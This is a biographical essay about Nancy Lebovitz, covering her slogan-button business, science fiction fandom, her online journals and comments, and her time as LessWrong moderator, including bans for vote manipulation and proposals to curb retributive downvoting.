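# Nancy Lebovitz: slogan buttons, science fiction fandom and LessWrong

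## Slogan buttons and science fiction fandom

Nancy Lebovitz runs a business selling slogan buttons (pin-back badges with a short text) and has long been active in science fiction fandom. Around 2009, Lebovitz began reading and commenting on Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, two connected websites about human reasoning, and became LessWrong's moderator in January 2015.

Overcoming Bias is a group blog on human error and rationality that started in November 2006, with Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky as its main authors. LessWrong is a community blog and forum on rationality that Yudkowsky founded in March 2009. Its users vote one another's posts and comments up or down, and a user's karma is the sum of those votes.

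### Fandom and conventions

Science fiction fandom is the community of science fiction readers who know one another through clubs, conventions, amateur magazines and online groups. Dusty Fleener, who sorted an Idaho fan club's papers for a university library and wrote a glossary to go with them, uses "fan" only for people who take part in fan activities and interact with other fans, so reading the books isn't enough. The glossary was worth writing because fans have many words of their own, such as "fen" for the plural of "fan", and before search engines a newcomer needed a friend in fandom to explain them.

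A convention is a gathering of fans, usually held over a weekend in a hotel. Fans traditionally organise it themselves or through a non-profit body. They put on talks, an art show, a costume event, games, films and a hospitality suite, along with a room where traders sell their wares, which matters most to a button seller. Fleener distinguishes these events from professional conventions, which companies may run for profit, with celebrity guests and higher prices. Fan-run conventions depend on volunteers. The most junior, called "gophers", often work in exchange for a refund of their membership fee, and most people who end up running conventions start this way.

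Between conventions, fans wrote to each other, at first mainly through amateur magazines called fanzines. These came out irregularly in small runs and might print personal essays next to convention advertisements. Some fans also joined amateur press associations, which collected members' small magazines and posted the whole bundle to everyone on a mailing list. Members replied to each other in the next bundle, so an argument could run for months, like a slow comment thread on paper. Many fans were used to arguing in writing with acquaintances they rarely met well before online forums existed.

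### Why fans wear buttons

A button maker prints a slogan on a paper disc, covers it with clear film and uses a hand press to crimp both around a metal shell with a pin at the back. Once the equipment became common and affordable, many fan artists began to sell buttons of their own art, according to Fanlore, a wiki about fan history.

Buttons help strangers at a convention, who probably have something in common, find out what it is. Fans use them to show which series they follow, or to make a joke that only other followers will get. Fanlore records that two fans of the television series *Forever Knight* made pins for one convention so that members of the fandom's factions could recognize each other. At another convention, somebody brought a pile of buttons that identified the wearer as a member of the Marian Kelly Fan Club. Kelly was a writer who was well known in a small circle. One wearer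 remembered getting stuck in a lift with hotel guests who wanted to know who she was.

Jokes of this kind can go out of date quickly. Scott Edelman has described one that began with fans mocking name-droppers who would mention breakfast with "Bob", then lean in to add "you know, Silverberg", meaning the novelist Robert Silverberg. Someone decided that the writer Pat Cadigan deserved more than a murmured surname, so she became "PAT CADIGAN, WOMAN OF DESTINY". Edelman and a number of other people printed this on buttons. The button was funny to anyone who had been there that year, but it's hard to imagine it selling to anyone else. A trader who wants to keep a slogan in stock for years presumably needs one that works without the backstory.

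In *Other buttons*, Jed went through a bag of buttons left over from years of going to conventions. Some are wordplay ("Incorrigible punster; do not incorrige"), some express moods ("PANIC NOW and avoid the rush"), and many are political ("Anarchy: it's not the law, it's just a good idea"). One reads "Wearing buttons is not enough". Nothing connects these buttons with Lebovitz, but they give a fair idea of what fans wore.

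It takes more nerve to wear a button that states an opinion than one with a pun. Jed owned two buttons saying "Don't call me 'girl'" and had never dared to wear either. According to one fan's account on Fanlore, the owner of the hotel at an early convention in Leicester was already nervous about the guests, and the buttons made it worse. Jed also warns that several of the buttons were gifts and that the slogans don't necessarily express their owner's views. A seller is even less likely to agree with every slogan when there are several thousand, so a button catalogue is much better evidence of what customers like to say than of what the seller believes.

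### A catalogue of 5,000 slogans

Lebovitz described running such a catalogue in a LessWrong discussion about finding paid work. Another user had mentioned selling buttons online from a shop with a couple of dozen images. The owner of a much larger button business replied, curious how much a seller could do with so few. The owner is called Nancy in a third comment, and given the trade, it is fairly safe to identify her as Lebovitz.

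The larger business had about 5,000 slogans, and Lebovitz admitted to having an "ugh field" about doing much with it. An ugh field, in LessWrong slang, is a learned aversion. After a bad experience with a task, such as an overdue tax form, a person feels a small flinch whenever it comes to mind. Turning to another thought brings relief, which reinforces the habit of turning away, and eventually the person may hardly notice that there is anything to avoid. Lebovitz partly attributed her aversion to the size of the catalogue, which meant that any significant change took a lot of work.

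A programmer in the discussion asked whether software could take over whatever work grew with the number of buttons. Lebovitz replied that posting pictures takes more work as the catalogue grows, because every slogan needs its own image, but a script that makes ordering easier only has to be written once, however many slogans there are. Such a script is also more useful for a big catalogue, since customers need more help ordering from thousands of slogans than from twenty.

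Suppose, as a made-up example, that a picture takes five minutes to prepare and post. A shop with 24 designs can replace all its pictures in two hours. A shop with 5,000 needs about 417 hours, or more than ten 40-hour weeks, and for most of that time the site shows a mixture of old and new pictures. An aversion could easily develop, because the work is tedious and an afternoon of it completes perhaps one per cent of the job. Although someone would have to write it, the ordering script looks like a better place to start.

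The owner of the small shop also had an ugh field, and had stalled on much the same chores despite having a tiny range. This suggests that size was only part of the problem, as Lebovitz had said. The seller mostly made custom buttons, in quantities of one to ten, and wanted to make it as easy as possible for customers to turn an idea into a finished button. Customers still had to arrange their designs by email, which the seller considered unnecessary but hadn't got round to changing. A new set of designs and its page were ready but were waiting for photographs, because small, round, shiny things are difficult to photograph.

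Both sellers also disliked setting prices. The small shop couldn't match factory prices on bulk orders and still make a profit. Someone, apparently Lebovitz again, replied that the trouble may come from the delusion that one can get a price right at all. Some prices are definitely too high and others definitely too low, but in between is a broad range where the seller might as well name a figure, with decent odds that the buyer will accept it. This seems to me good advice for any seller stuck on a quotation, because checking that a price isn't absurd is much easier than finding the correct one.

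The same commenter then wondered whether even "too high" and "too low" were right, because prices for used books on Amazon didn't seem to settle at any one level. Another user suggested shipping costs as the reason. The commenter replied with prices for *Time and Again*, a novel by the science fiction writer Clifford Simak. New copies cost from $48 to $130 and copies in good condition from 50 cents to $23, and the sellers' ratings had little to do with what they charged. Shipping can explain why a cheap book is barely worth posting, but it does much less to explain why one good copy costs forty-six times as much as another of about the same weight.

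The commenter also said it took three tries to find a book with such a pattern, and named the two that lacked it, Robert Heinlein's *Expanded Universe* and A. S. Byatt's *Possession*. One book in three is weak support for the further remark that the pattern isn't rare among older science fiction, though readers can see this only because the commenter reported the misses.

### Journals and fan writing

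Lebovitz has also written online outside LessWrong, on the journal sites where much of fandom talked during the 2000s. She kept a LiveJournal under the handle nancylebov and has a journal under the same name on Dreamwidth, a similar site that runs on a version of LiveJournal's code. Brad Fitzpatrick created LiveJournal in 1999. According to Fanlore's *LiveJournal* page, fans began using it in the early 2000s to post stories and commentary and reply to one another, and its popularity with them faded about a decade later.

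On one day in early June, three months after LessWrong opened, nancylebov (2009) posted about horror fiction, mathematics teaching and puzzle games. The horror entry recommends William Browning Spencer's *Resume with Monsters*, a novel in which Lovecraftian monsters are less frightening than a bad job. The mathematics entry quotes at length from *Lockhart's Lament*, an essay arguing that schools drill pupils in exercises and never give them a real problem to struggle with. In both, she thanks the LiveJournal user who supplied the link.

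In the entry on games, Lebovitz responded to another LiveJournal user who had divided games into those that appeal to male instincts for hunting and fighting and those that appeal to female instincts for nurturing. Lebovitz objected that this leaves out Tetris, Minesweeper and every other game that rewards the player for getting things to match neatly. Lebovitz thought the desire to do this was also an instinct, because otherwise people wouldn't spend so much time on such games, and suspected that civilization would be impossible without it. The objection is sound, but the claim about instinct is weaker, because people can also spend hours on a game to satisfy a taste they have learned. In a footnote, Lebovitz added that Tetris also satisfies a wish to drop things from a height and have them slot into place, a pleasure that Lebovitz found ordinary life doesn't offer.

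The later entries include much that fans would call fan writing. In the early 2020s nancylebov reread *The Hobbit* and posted notes on how Tolkien built the book, first on Facebook and then on Dreamwidth, where they would be easier to find and might start further discussion. Lebovitz admired how much economics and geography went into the escape by barrel, and noticed more alliteration, a device of Norse poetry, in the battle scenes than elsewhere. Lebovitz also complained that Tolkien keeps calling the hobbit's head and face "little", as though human size were the normal case, when he could simply have written that Bilbo's face was set and grim.

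Another entry outlines a story in which the Ring from *The Lord of the Rings* slowly changes its mind. Decades among hobbits make it less like its maker, Sauron. The turning point comes when it tempts Sam with a garden the size of a continent and encounters his love of a garden small enough to tend himself. In the end it helps Gollum seize it and fall into the fire. Lebovitz might never write the full story, and offered the idea free to anyone who would, with credit "appreciated but not demanded". Lebovitz also shared a Christmas poem by the science fiction writer R. A. Lafferty, found in the files of a science fiction poetry magazine and meant for an issue that never appeared.

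Material also moved between LessWrong and the journals. In a LiveJournal post later revived on Dreamwidth, Lebovitz copied a piece by PJ Eby about how people on LessWrong misread teasing. Eby theorized that most people tease like dogs at play, that geeks react like cats under attack, and that geeks would gain a lot by learning to "speak dog". Lebovitz asked readers whether the description was accurate and declined to endorse the advice. Lebovitz suspected that a lot of the difficulty comes from dogs who mean no harm but don't know how to tone it down around cats, or are so fond of their usual manner that they don't see why they should.

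## How Lebovitz came to Overcoming Bias and LessWrong

Overcoming Bias had been running for a little over two years when Yudkowsky founded LessWrong. He started the new site with posts he had already written for Overcoming Bias, according to a history on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. The posts formed "sequences", collections on one theme to be read in a fixed order. The blogger Scott Alexander joined as a regular contributor soon afterwards.

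The move to LessWrong made more difference to readers than to Yudkowsky, because readers with enough karma could now publish posts too. On Overcoming Bias, they had mainly commented on what its authors wrote.

Lebovitz began commenting at about this time, but how Lebovitz found the two sites is unclear. Lebovitz is unlikely to have arrived through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's very long fan fiction, as many newcomers did. Yudkowsky only began publishing it in February 2010, and Lebovitz was probably reading LessWrong by then.

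### What newcomers met

In a welcome message that others helped to word, a user called MBlume warned new members that the regulars had been having the same conversation for some years and had developed a specialised way of talking. Newcomers could look words up on the site's wiki or just ask. Anyone from fandom would have found this familiar, because Fleener found that strangers there also needed a glossary or a patient friend.

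MBlume welcomed religious readers but told them to expect other commenters to treat religion as an open-and-shut case. MBlume advised people who had come to teach the site about a subject to raise it in the welcome thread first, where they could learn from the replies what members already knew and what still needed explaining.

MBlume also asked newcomers not to take votes too personally. Votes were mainly meant to move the most useful comments to the top of the page, and many regulars had seen their own early comments voted down. The advice was sensible, but it must have been hard to follow, because the same votes determined when a member could publish a post.

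In *Welcome to Less Wrong! (2010-2011)*, a thread of 805 comments, a physicist reported finding no technical flaws in Yudkowsky's sequence on quantum mechanics. The introduction drew so many upvotes that the physicist came back to ask why, and whether it was the praise or the brevity. Another user, Normal_Anomaly, explained that many people had read the sequence, most of them unable to check the physics themselves, and badly wanted to know whether they had absorbed any mistakes.

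Knowledge of that kind doesn't have to come from a university. Two button sellers compared notes in a discussion of paid work, and few others on a forum about reasoning could have said from experience how a shop's chores grow with its catalogue. Knowledge of physics was easier to find. Of three newcomers who introduced themselves at length in the welcome thread, two were physicists and one was about to graduate in chemistry.

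One of the physicists had been a good college debater and had studied logical fallacies to get better at it, but found that the fallacies were the standard techniques of debating. The physicist concluded that the point of debating was to prove the other person wrong and that clever people were wasting their intelligence on it, and found LessWrong a relief.

### A reply in the welcome thread

Lebovitz replied to the chemistry student, who had followed a Facebook post to the Harry Potter story and from there to LessWrong. The student's introduction included a story about the Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle. Lebovitz's reply seems to date from 2010 or 2011, so it is early but unlikely to be Lebovitz's first comment on the site.

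Lebovitz said it was good to see someone care so much about whether they understood the world, and then quoted *Being Wrong*, a book by the journalist Kathryn Schulz: "How does being wrong feel? Exactly like being right." Lebovitz said the quotation was approximate.

The line suits the Monty Hall problem very well. A game show contestant chooses one of three doors, knowing that one hides a car and the other two hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, always opens another door with a goat behind it and offers the contestant the chance to switch to the last door. Most people feel certain that switching makes no difference, because two doors remain and the car could be behind either.

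They are wrong. Suppose the contestant picks door A. If the car is behind A, switching loses. If it is behind B, the host has to open C, and switching wins. If it is behind C, he has to open B, and switching wins again. The three cases are equally likely, so switching wins two times in three. People who give the wrong answer don't usually feel any doubt, and many will defend it at length.

Schulz's line is a bit too strong if taken literally. People often feel uneasy about a belief that later turns out to be false, and that unease is some reason to doubt it. But someone who already feels sure can't check the belief by consulting that feeling again. A better check would be to play the game thirty times with a friend and three playing cards. Someone who never switches should win about ten times, and someone who always switches should win about twenty.

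Other members voted Lebovitz's reply up to four points and one from a user called Alicorn up to nine. Alicorn had loved the Monty Hall story and suggested that the student post it separately in the site's discussion section. Alicorn's reply was probably the more useful welcome, since it gave a nervous newcomer something to do next.

### Comments on Slate Star Codex

Around 2013 Yudkowsky turned mainly to writing fan fiction, and Alexander started his own blog, Slate Star Codex, where he published most of his new work. The EA Forum's history gives these as two of the causes of a decline in the quality and frequency of LessWrong's posts. By 2015, the year Lebovitz became moderator, the site was much less active. Activity recovered after a full-time team relaunched the site on new software in late 2017.

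Lebovitz also commented on Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex, which had an open thread twice a week where readers could raise any topic. *Open Thread 103.25* (2018) drew 630 responses, including discussions of why the royal family shunned Edward VIII after he abdicated and whether the United States could have invaded Britain in 1947.

In that thread Lebovitz linked to an article from NPR, the American public radio network, about grandmothers and human evolution. Women live for decades after menopause, which is puzzling if evolution favours whoever leaves the most descendants. One proposed explanation is that older women gathered food for their grandchildren, so more of the children survived and their mothers could have the next baby sooner. In Lebovitz's summary, the argument was that women supplied most of the food in hunter-gatherer societies.

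Lebovitz doubted that part because the evidence came from close study of one living tribe, and people at earlier stages of human evolution might have had more meat. Lebovitz was also a little surprised that nobody in the tribe seemed to hunt small game. The rest seemed more plausible to Lebovitz. If children need food from more adults than their mother, that would help explain why humans are so social. Lebovitz had also read that only grandmothers on the mother's side make a big difference to children.

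The best reply came from a commenter called Nornagest, who gave reasons for the doubt. Farmers and herders took the good land long ago, so the remaining hunter-gatherers live in places nobody else wanted, while their ancestors mostly lived where food was plentiful. Diets also vary between groups. When Nornagest had last looked into it, the share of calories from meat ran from about 15 per cent to more than 90, or to roughly 70 without the Inuit and related peoples. Anyone who studies a single tribe could therefore conclude that hunter-gatherers eat little meat or that they eat mostly meat. A short visit can also mislead, because food changes with the seasons and the hosts may serve an anthropologist something better than they normally eat.

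Another commenter, arlie, pointed out that this was far from the first study to find that gatherers provide much of the food. For about forty years, arlie had been reading that outside the Arctic, gathering provides the steady supply and hunting a prized luxury. This is a fair answer to the complaint about relying on one tribe, but not to the complaint about land. If every living group of foragers is on poor land, ten studies of ten groups can all agree and still be wrong about the distant past. Nobody in the exchange refuted Lebovitz's guess about meat, but nobody produced evidence from the period in question.

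A third commenter, baconbits9, was willing to accept the figures but argued that calories are the wrong way to judge hunting. People can't eat grass or most leaves, but they can eat rabbits that feed on them. Hunters also remove animals that would have eaten the young sweet potato shoots, which leaves more sweet potatoes to harvest later in the year. Hunting a bear makes more sense when one counts the berries it would have eaten and the people it might have attacked, even if it looks absurd for the meat alone.

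Then baconbits9 applied the argument to the grandmothers. Suppose the ground around a camp can yield 100 baskets of roots a month without harm, and the women can already collect 100. If the men dig too, the camp still gets 100 baskets, or it takes more and goes short the following year, so even a poor hunter contributes more by going away to hunt. On this view, old women can feed a camp partly because young men are off doing something else. If the men stayed to dig, the grandmothers' work would become nearly worthless, since others could do it.

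This clever argument shows why a table of who brought home which calories can mislead. But baconbits9 offered no measurements, and how much the argument matters depends on whether the groups were close to exhausting their land. Another commenter, marshwiggle, added that a band of hunters is also a defence force that trains constantly and produces some food while doing so. Unfortunately, nobody addressed Lebovitz's question about small game. Women, children and old people could have caught rabbits and birds close to camp, and if they did, the neat division between men who hunt and women who gather looks doubtful.

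A year later, in August 2019, Lebovitz started another discussion in Slate Star Codex's *Open Thread 133.5* (2019) by asking readers what they thought of Nassim Taleb's views on IQ. Taleb is an essayist known for his books on risk and a harsh critic of intelligence testing. The comment also included the suggestion that IQ tests and the SAT, the American college entrance exam, select for "a sort of ADD" (attention deficit disorder), provided it is the right sort.

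The thought is presumably that such tests consist of many short, unrelated problems with a time limit. They may favour people who can concentrate on a small puzzle, drop it and move on to the next, which is a different talent from staying with one hard problem for a year. If so, scores should predict success at quick, varied work better than success at long projects, and researchers could check this. The complaint is narrower than saying that the tests measure nothing.

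Alexander closed Slate Star Codex in 2020 and opened a successor, Astral Codex Ten, the following year. It is unclear whether Lebovitz has been active there in 2025 and 2026, although the Dreamwidth notes on *The Hobbit* show that Lebovitz was still starting public discussions in the early 2020s. Lebovitz's views on AI risk, a frequent subject on LessWrong, are also unclear and can't be inferred from membership of the forum.

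## Moderating LessWrong

On 13 January 2015, LessWrong's moderator, Viliam_Bur, announced that he would soon be too busy for the job and that Lebovitz would take over. He told users to send complaints and requests for investigation to her from then on, though preferably not all in the first week. He promised to close a few old cases by the end of the month or hand them over.

Lebovitz repeated the news in Discussion less than two hours later, because some people didn't read Main, the more formal section where Viliam_Bur had posted it. In LessWrong's list of posts, Lebovitz's notice, a few lines of administrative news, has 134 points and Viliam_Bur's has 43. The gap is hard to interpret, because the two notices had different readers and some people may have voted for both. But only one of the 50 latest posts on the site that evening scored higher than Lebovitz's.

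Moderators had few powers and few rules. They mostly removed spam, and users were supposed to downvote bad comments. Viliam_Bur later estimated that, spammers aside, LessWrong banned fewer than one account a year. Lebovitz banned two in the first twelve months.

### The ban on advancedatheist

The first was a user called advancedatheist, who repeatedly wrote in the open threads about involuntary celibacy, the situation of men who, like him, want sex but can't find a partner. Readers usually voted these comments down, but he kept posting them. He also wrote about cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them, and at least one reader found those comments interesting.

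In October 2015 another user complained that he was abusing the voting system. The user had just watched one of his long comments rise from -10 to 0 in three minutes and then gain another 7 points in about five, while a second comment also jumped by 7. A gain of 17 points in about eight minutes is very odd for a comment that nearly everyone had disliked, and spare accounts are the obvious explanation. But nobody produced voting records, and one user thought asking for them was futile because the database was hard to work with and the programmers had little time.

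Lebovitz announced the ban in an open thread. The last straw was a comment that Lebovitz considered too close to proposing that women be distributed to men they didn't want sex with. The possible vote fraud "probably didn't help". Lebovitz claimed to be more tolerant of nastiness than some people, and to find bigotry much easier to tolerate than bigoted policy proposals.

Many users were glad to see him go, but several disliked the reason for the ban. One argued that the site should ban people for the content of a proposal only if the law might ban it too, as with an imminent threat of harm. Another would have accepted a ban for proven vote fraud, but thought that banning someone over what one moderator "can tolerate" set a murky precedent. A third asked what would happen to an Indian user who said that, in their culture, parents decide whom a woman marries. Someone asked in reply whether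 this user would say it once or keep saying it despite the downvotes.

There was also a dispute about what advancedatheist had proposed. One critic read the comment Lebovitz had linked to as a call to ban sex outside marriage and called her description of it ridiculously exaggerated. The critic then searched advancedatheist's history, found a comment recommending that parents marry their daughters off young, and conceded that he did hold the view Lebovitz described, although the linked comment didn't show it. Lebovitz was probably right about his views, but the single comment cited as the reason for the ban seems to have been weak evidence of them.

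Lebovitz sympathised with the wish for rules but found them hard to devise, and thought a moderator so tolerant about content was unlikely to lose their temper with many people. Lebovitz also did not accept a duty to switch off "system 1" (psychologists' term for fast, intuitive judgement) when dealing with ideas hostile to the moderator's own interests. As evidence of a good sense of the community, Lebovitz mentioned a long history on the site with about 92 per cent positive votes, the upvotes on the January announcement, and being offered the job without asking for it.

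This is decent evidence that people liked Lebovitz's comments and trusted the appointment. It's weaker evidence that bans would be fair, since a popular commenter can still be unfair to an unpopular one. Users also can't predict from it what will get them banned.

Other people made a better case for the decision than Lebovitz did. One commenter counted four failings in advancedatheist's conduct and thought that any three should be enough for a ban, while a rule based on only one would do harm. Another user later compared his score, 59 per cent positive, with the 88, 91 and 93 per cent of three users who held similar positions but expressed them more politely. If he was inflating his score, the real gap was even wider. This suggests that LessWrong's voters were objecting to more than his opinions, and a ban for ignoring them month after month would have been easier to defend than a ban for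 one comment. One supporter of the ban thought he should have had a formal warning first, which would have taken little effort.

### Eugine_Nier and retributive downvoting

The second ban concerned retributive downvoting, the practice of voting down many of one person's posts and comments to punish that person, regardless of what each one says. Viliam_Bur described how the target writes a comment that somebody disagrees with and, a few hours later, has lost hundreds of karma points because that person has gone through the target's whole history. A newcomer may think the entire community has turned on them. An experienced user learns to avoid the topics that provoke it, so a single voter can gain a lot of control over what everyone else discusses.

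LessWrong had banned a user called Eugine_Nier for mass downvoting in July 2014. The case began when a programmer at Trike Apps, which maintained the site without charge, looked into one user's complaint. Kaj_Sotala shared the programmer's message, with the names removed, in *Policy for dealing with users suspected/guilty of mass-downvote harassment?* (2014). The programmer reported that one account had downvoted over half of the complainant's comments, hundreds in all, while the next-largest downvoter had given 15 downvotes.

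Kaj_Sotala was a moderator at the time. By his own account, he had never signed up for the role, and someone just told him one day that he had it. He treated the downvoting as harassment and banned Eugine_Nier permanently. Critics replied that the site had given moderators their powers only to delete spam, and that taking away Eugine_Nier's ability to downvote would have been enough, since some of his comments were good.

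The evidence was rarely so clear. One of Eugine_Nier's other targets had received 26 times as many downvotes from him as from the next person. But when Kaj_Sotala checked who had downvoted brazil84, the largest downvoters had cast 150, 74, 55 and 36 downvotes, and he couldn't tell whether this was a vendetta or many people disliking many comments. Lebovitz may also have been a victim before having to judge such cases. Kaj_Sotala had the programmers check who had been downvoting Lebovitz, but found too little to establish abuse.

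A large number of downvotes didn't automatically lead to a ban either. Another user, who had a balance of 1,625 downvotes against MugaSofer, received only a warning. Kaj_Sotala knew of no other victims, and MugaSofer didn't want mass downvoters banned. The user later apologised to MugaSofer and explained. Six weeks after the Eugine_Nier ban, Kaj_Sotala published a post on future investigations. Its title, as listed in *LW Moderation*, LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, ends "or, I don't want to deal with this stuff".

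### The ban on Voiceofra

Eugine_Nier came back as Azathoth123, lost that account too, and then apparently came back as Voiceofra. In August 2015 a user publicly called for a ban on Voiceofra, saying that many people knew who it was and had been willing to give him another chance if he stopped the mass downvoting, but that he seemed to have started again. Somebody asked what a third ban would achieve when he could open a fourth account. A reply, presumably from Lebovitz as moderator, asked anyone who suspected a campaign against them to get in touch.

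Lebovitz announced the ban on 23 December, after the site's technical support had supplied what Lebovitz considered sufficient evidence. Lebovitz later said there had been over 800 downvotes aimed at just three people.

Lebovitz gave Voiceofra no warning or hearing, saying that notice would have given him more chances to downvote. One commenter objected that moderators should always show the accused the evidence and ask for another explanation, because otherwise someone wrongly implicated by the data gets no justice. The commenter added that Lebovitz's reason held only if the site had no other way to stop Voiceofra from voting or to cancel his votes afterwards. Another user said the announcement would have frightened anyone who didn't already trust Lebovitz or know Voiceofra's history.

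The objection about a hearing is generally right, as the brazil84 figures show. It is less persuasive here because the total was so large and this was believed to be a man who had already been permanently banned. But Lebovitz's reason for acting without notice may have had a practical flaw. After the 2014 ban, a user noticed that banned accounts apparently couldn't post but could still vote. If that was still true in December 2015, the ban alone didn't protect the three victims.

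Some users wanted less procedure. One advised Lebovitz to declare a dictatorship and ban people at whim, arguing that publishing rules only encourages people to bend them. Someone else pointed out that LessWrong wasn't Lebovitz's personal blog.

### Proposals to limit downvoting

Lebovitz was "sick of dealing with this stuff" and wanted to make spiteful downvoting impossible, or at least difficult, rather than keep hunting for culprits. The announcement suggested a limit of five downvotes a week on material more than a month old. Lebovitz thought that five was well below the number that would cause trouble and that fifteen would start to look like "karma-vampirism" if someone was pursuing a vendetta, but admitted to not downvoting much and perhaps wrongly assuming the same of others.

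If all 800 of Voiceofra's votes had been on old material, the limit would have spread them over 160 weeks, or just over three years. A campaign begun on the day of the announcement would have ended in January 2019, and each of the three victims would have lost fewer than two points a week on average. Few people would notice a loss that small, let alone leave because of it. At fifteen votes a week, the same campaign would have taken about a year.

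But the limit applied to each account, and this man could easily open more. With ten accounts he could have cast 50 votes a week and finished in 16 weeks. He could also have voted down everything his victims wrote from then on, since new comments were exempt. Lebovitz recognised this second gap but thought people who downvoted current material were at least easier to notice. One user objected to the limit because they didn't want to discourage anyone from reading old posts and voting on them.

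Other users had plenty of alternatives:

- Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs a daily script that looks for serial voting and reverses it. LessWrong could do the same.
- Reddit closes old threads to voting altogether.
- LessWrong could make votes public, although one user predicted "LOTS of drama, enemy lists, political intrigue".
- Users with less than 80 per cent positive votes could lose the right to downvote. Voiceofra had 68 per cent.
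- A downvote on an old comment could cost the voter as much karma as it cost the target.

One proposal was to weight each vote by the information it carries. If a reader downvotes everything you write, another downvote from that reader gives no information about your latest comment, so it should count for nothing. In the simplest version, a reader who has seen all your comments and downvotes a fraction *p* of them takes away log₂(1/*p*) points with each downvote. That is one point for a reader who downvotes half of them and zero for a reader who downvotes them all.

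Suppose you have written 100 comments. If an enemy downvotes them all, you lose 100 points under ordinary voting and none under this scheme. But an enemy who knows the formula can downvote only 37 of them. Each vote is then worth about 1.43 points, so you lose 53 points, compared with 37 under ordinary voting. The proposer preferred a more elaborate version that also took account of how the voter treats everyone else. This might help, but a patient enemy could probably study that version too.

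Lebovitz had worried about the five-vote limit, saying that highly specific rules invite people to game them. One user mocked the idea, asking whether the rule of law was also a mistake and whether a benevolent philosopher-king would be harder to game. Another sent Lebovitz a suggestion privately, because it would work best if nobody else knew the details.

Automatic reversal looks like the best of these proposals. It gives the victims their karma back and leaves ordinary readers free to vote on old posts. Mistakes also do less damage, because a wrongly accused voter loses some votes but keeps the account. But somebody would have had to program it for a site that ran on an old, tangled version of Reddit's code. In *LessWrong 2.0*, a December 2015 post on whether to rebuild the site or close it to new posts, Vaniver quoted a user's complaint that its owners were running it in "pure maintenance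 mode".

### The 2016 bans and the end of the role

The same man kept coming back, and other moderators seem to have done much of the banning. Viliam_Bur signed the notice against The_Lion and The_Lion2 on 30 January 2016. He described it as a one-time action and referred further requests to Lebovitz, whom he called the currently active moderator. A notice in *Open Thread Feb 29* (2016) banned Old_Gold and said that such announcements would now appear in open threads, to avoid writing a new article each time. A later one banned Torchlight_Crimson and Crownless_Prince. It is unclear who signed these two notices, but their wording is so similar that one person probably wrote both.

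In the Old_Gold discussion, a user called gjm asked whether the site could undo all of the man's votes, and disclosed that he had been a target himself. Another user, Lumifer, doubted that this would discourage anyone, since the targets would already have been punished by the time a moderator reversed the votes. Lebovitz replied that the point was less to discourage the culprit than to encourage the people he had downvoted. This is a good answer, because the site needed those people to keep writing whether or not he stopped.

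By August 2016 the downvoting was affecting bystanders. In *Do you want to be like Kuro5hin?*, a post named after an older discussion site, Dentin (2016) described logging in to find a karma of -15, apparently because four comments had each been voted down to -10 in a thread started by Elo, one of the man's favourite targets. Dentin had taken years to earn a small amount of karma and threatened to stop using the site for anything except its archive.

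Lebovitz was "very angry" that one person had been able to nearly wreck LessWrong. In the same comment, Lebovitz thanked Vaniver for working on the code and admitted not having known of any progress. This suggests that the people who handled complaints were barely in contact with the people who could change the software.

A former moderator, apparently Viliam_Bur, explained later that year that moderators could only remove individual comments and ban individual users. They couldn't reverse votes or find spare accounts that never posted and existed only to upvote a user's other accounts. If they banned one of the man's accounts, he might need only ten seconds to open another.

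On 1 December 2016, Vaniver switched off downvoting for everyone until administrators could see who had voted on what (*Downvotes temporarily disabled*, 2016). An account had needed only 10 karma to downvote, and Vaniver thought that even a threshold of 1,000 might leave the man with twenty usable accounts. Everyone else could no longer downvote bad comments, but this was probably worth it after two and a half years of bans that hadn't worked.

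There seems to have been no announcement that Lebovitz had stopped moderating. The last clear evidence of Lebovitz being a moderator is Viliam_Bur's remark in January 2016. LessWrong's *Administration*, an undated wiki page that mentions commentary from January 2017, lists Vaniver as "benevolent dictator" and Elo as community administrator, but not Lebovitz. LessWrong's later team page doesn't list Lebovitz as a moderator either. Lebovitz probably stepped down, or gradually stopped moderating, in 2016 or 2017.

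To counter spare accounts, *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0* proposed giving more weight to the votes of users whom other trustworthy users had upvoted. The votes of twenty accounts that only upvoted one another would then carry very little weight. The plans for the relaunched site also included better tools for administrators to search for suspicious voting.

### The ban on Said Achmiz

In August 2025 the site banned Said Achmiz, a prolific and critical commenter, for three years. By then LessWrong had a full-time staff. Ruby, who led the team at one stage, described three people who worked closely together and checked with one another before any bigger decision. Lebovitz had announced both earlier bans in a few sentences. *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (habryka, 2025) takes about half an hour to read and has sections on whether there should be a justice process and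 what users could do if they disagreed.

Habryka, the head administrator, had spent around a hundred hours almost every year for seven years trying to teach Achmiz to comment well. No volunteer could reasonably spend that much time on one user. Achmiz couldn't complain of having had no warning, as Voiceofra might have.

The case was closer to advancedatheist's, because it turned on how someone commented, and counting votes could not settle that. Habryka's standard was good commenting "by my lights", which was as personal as Lebovitz's standard of what she could tolerate, though he explained his at far greater length. Achmiz retorted that he too had spent many hours over seven years trying to teach Habryka to run a forum properly. The post drew 419 comments, against 218 for the Voiceofra ban. The argument was still going in May 2026, when Zack_M_Davis published *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"*,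 a reply that takes about fifty minutes to read. Davis begins it with a tribute to Achmiz as the wisest person he knows.
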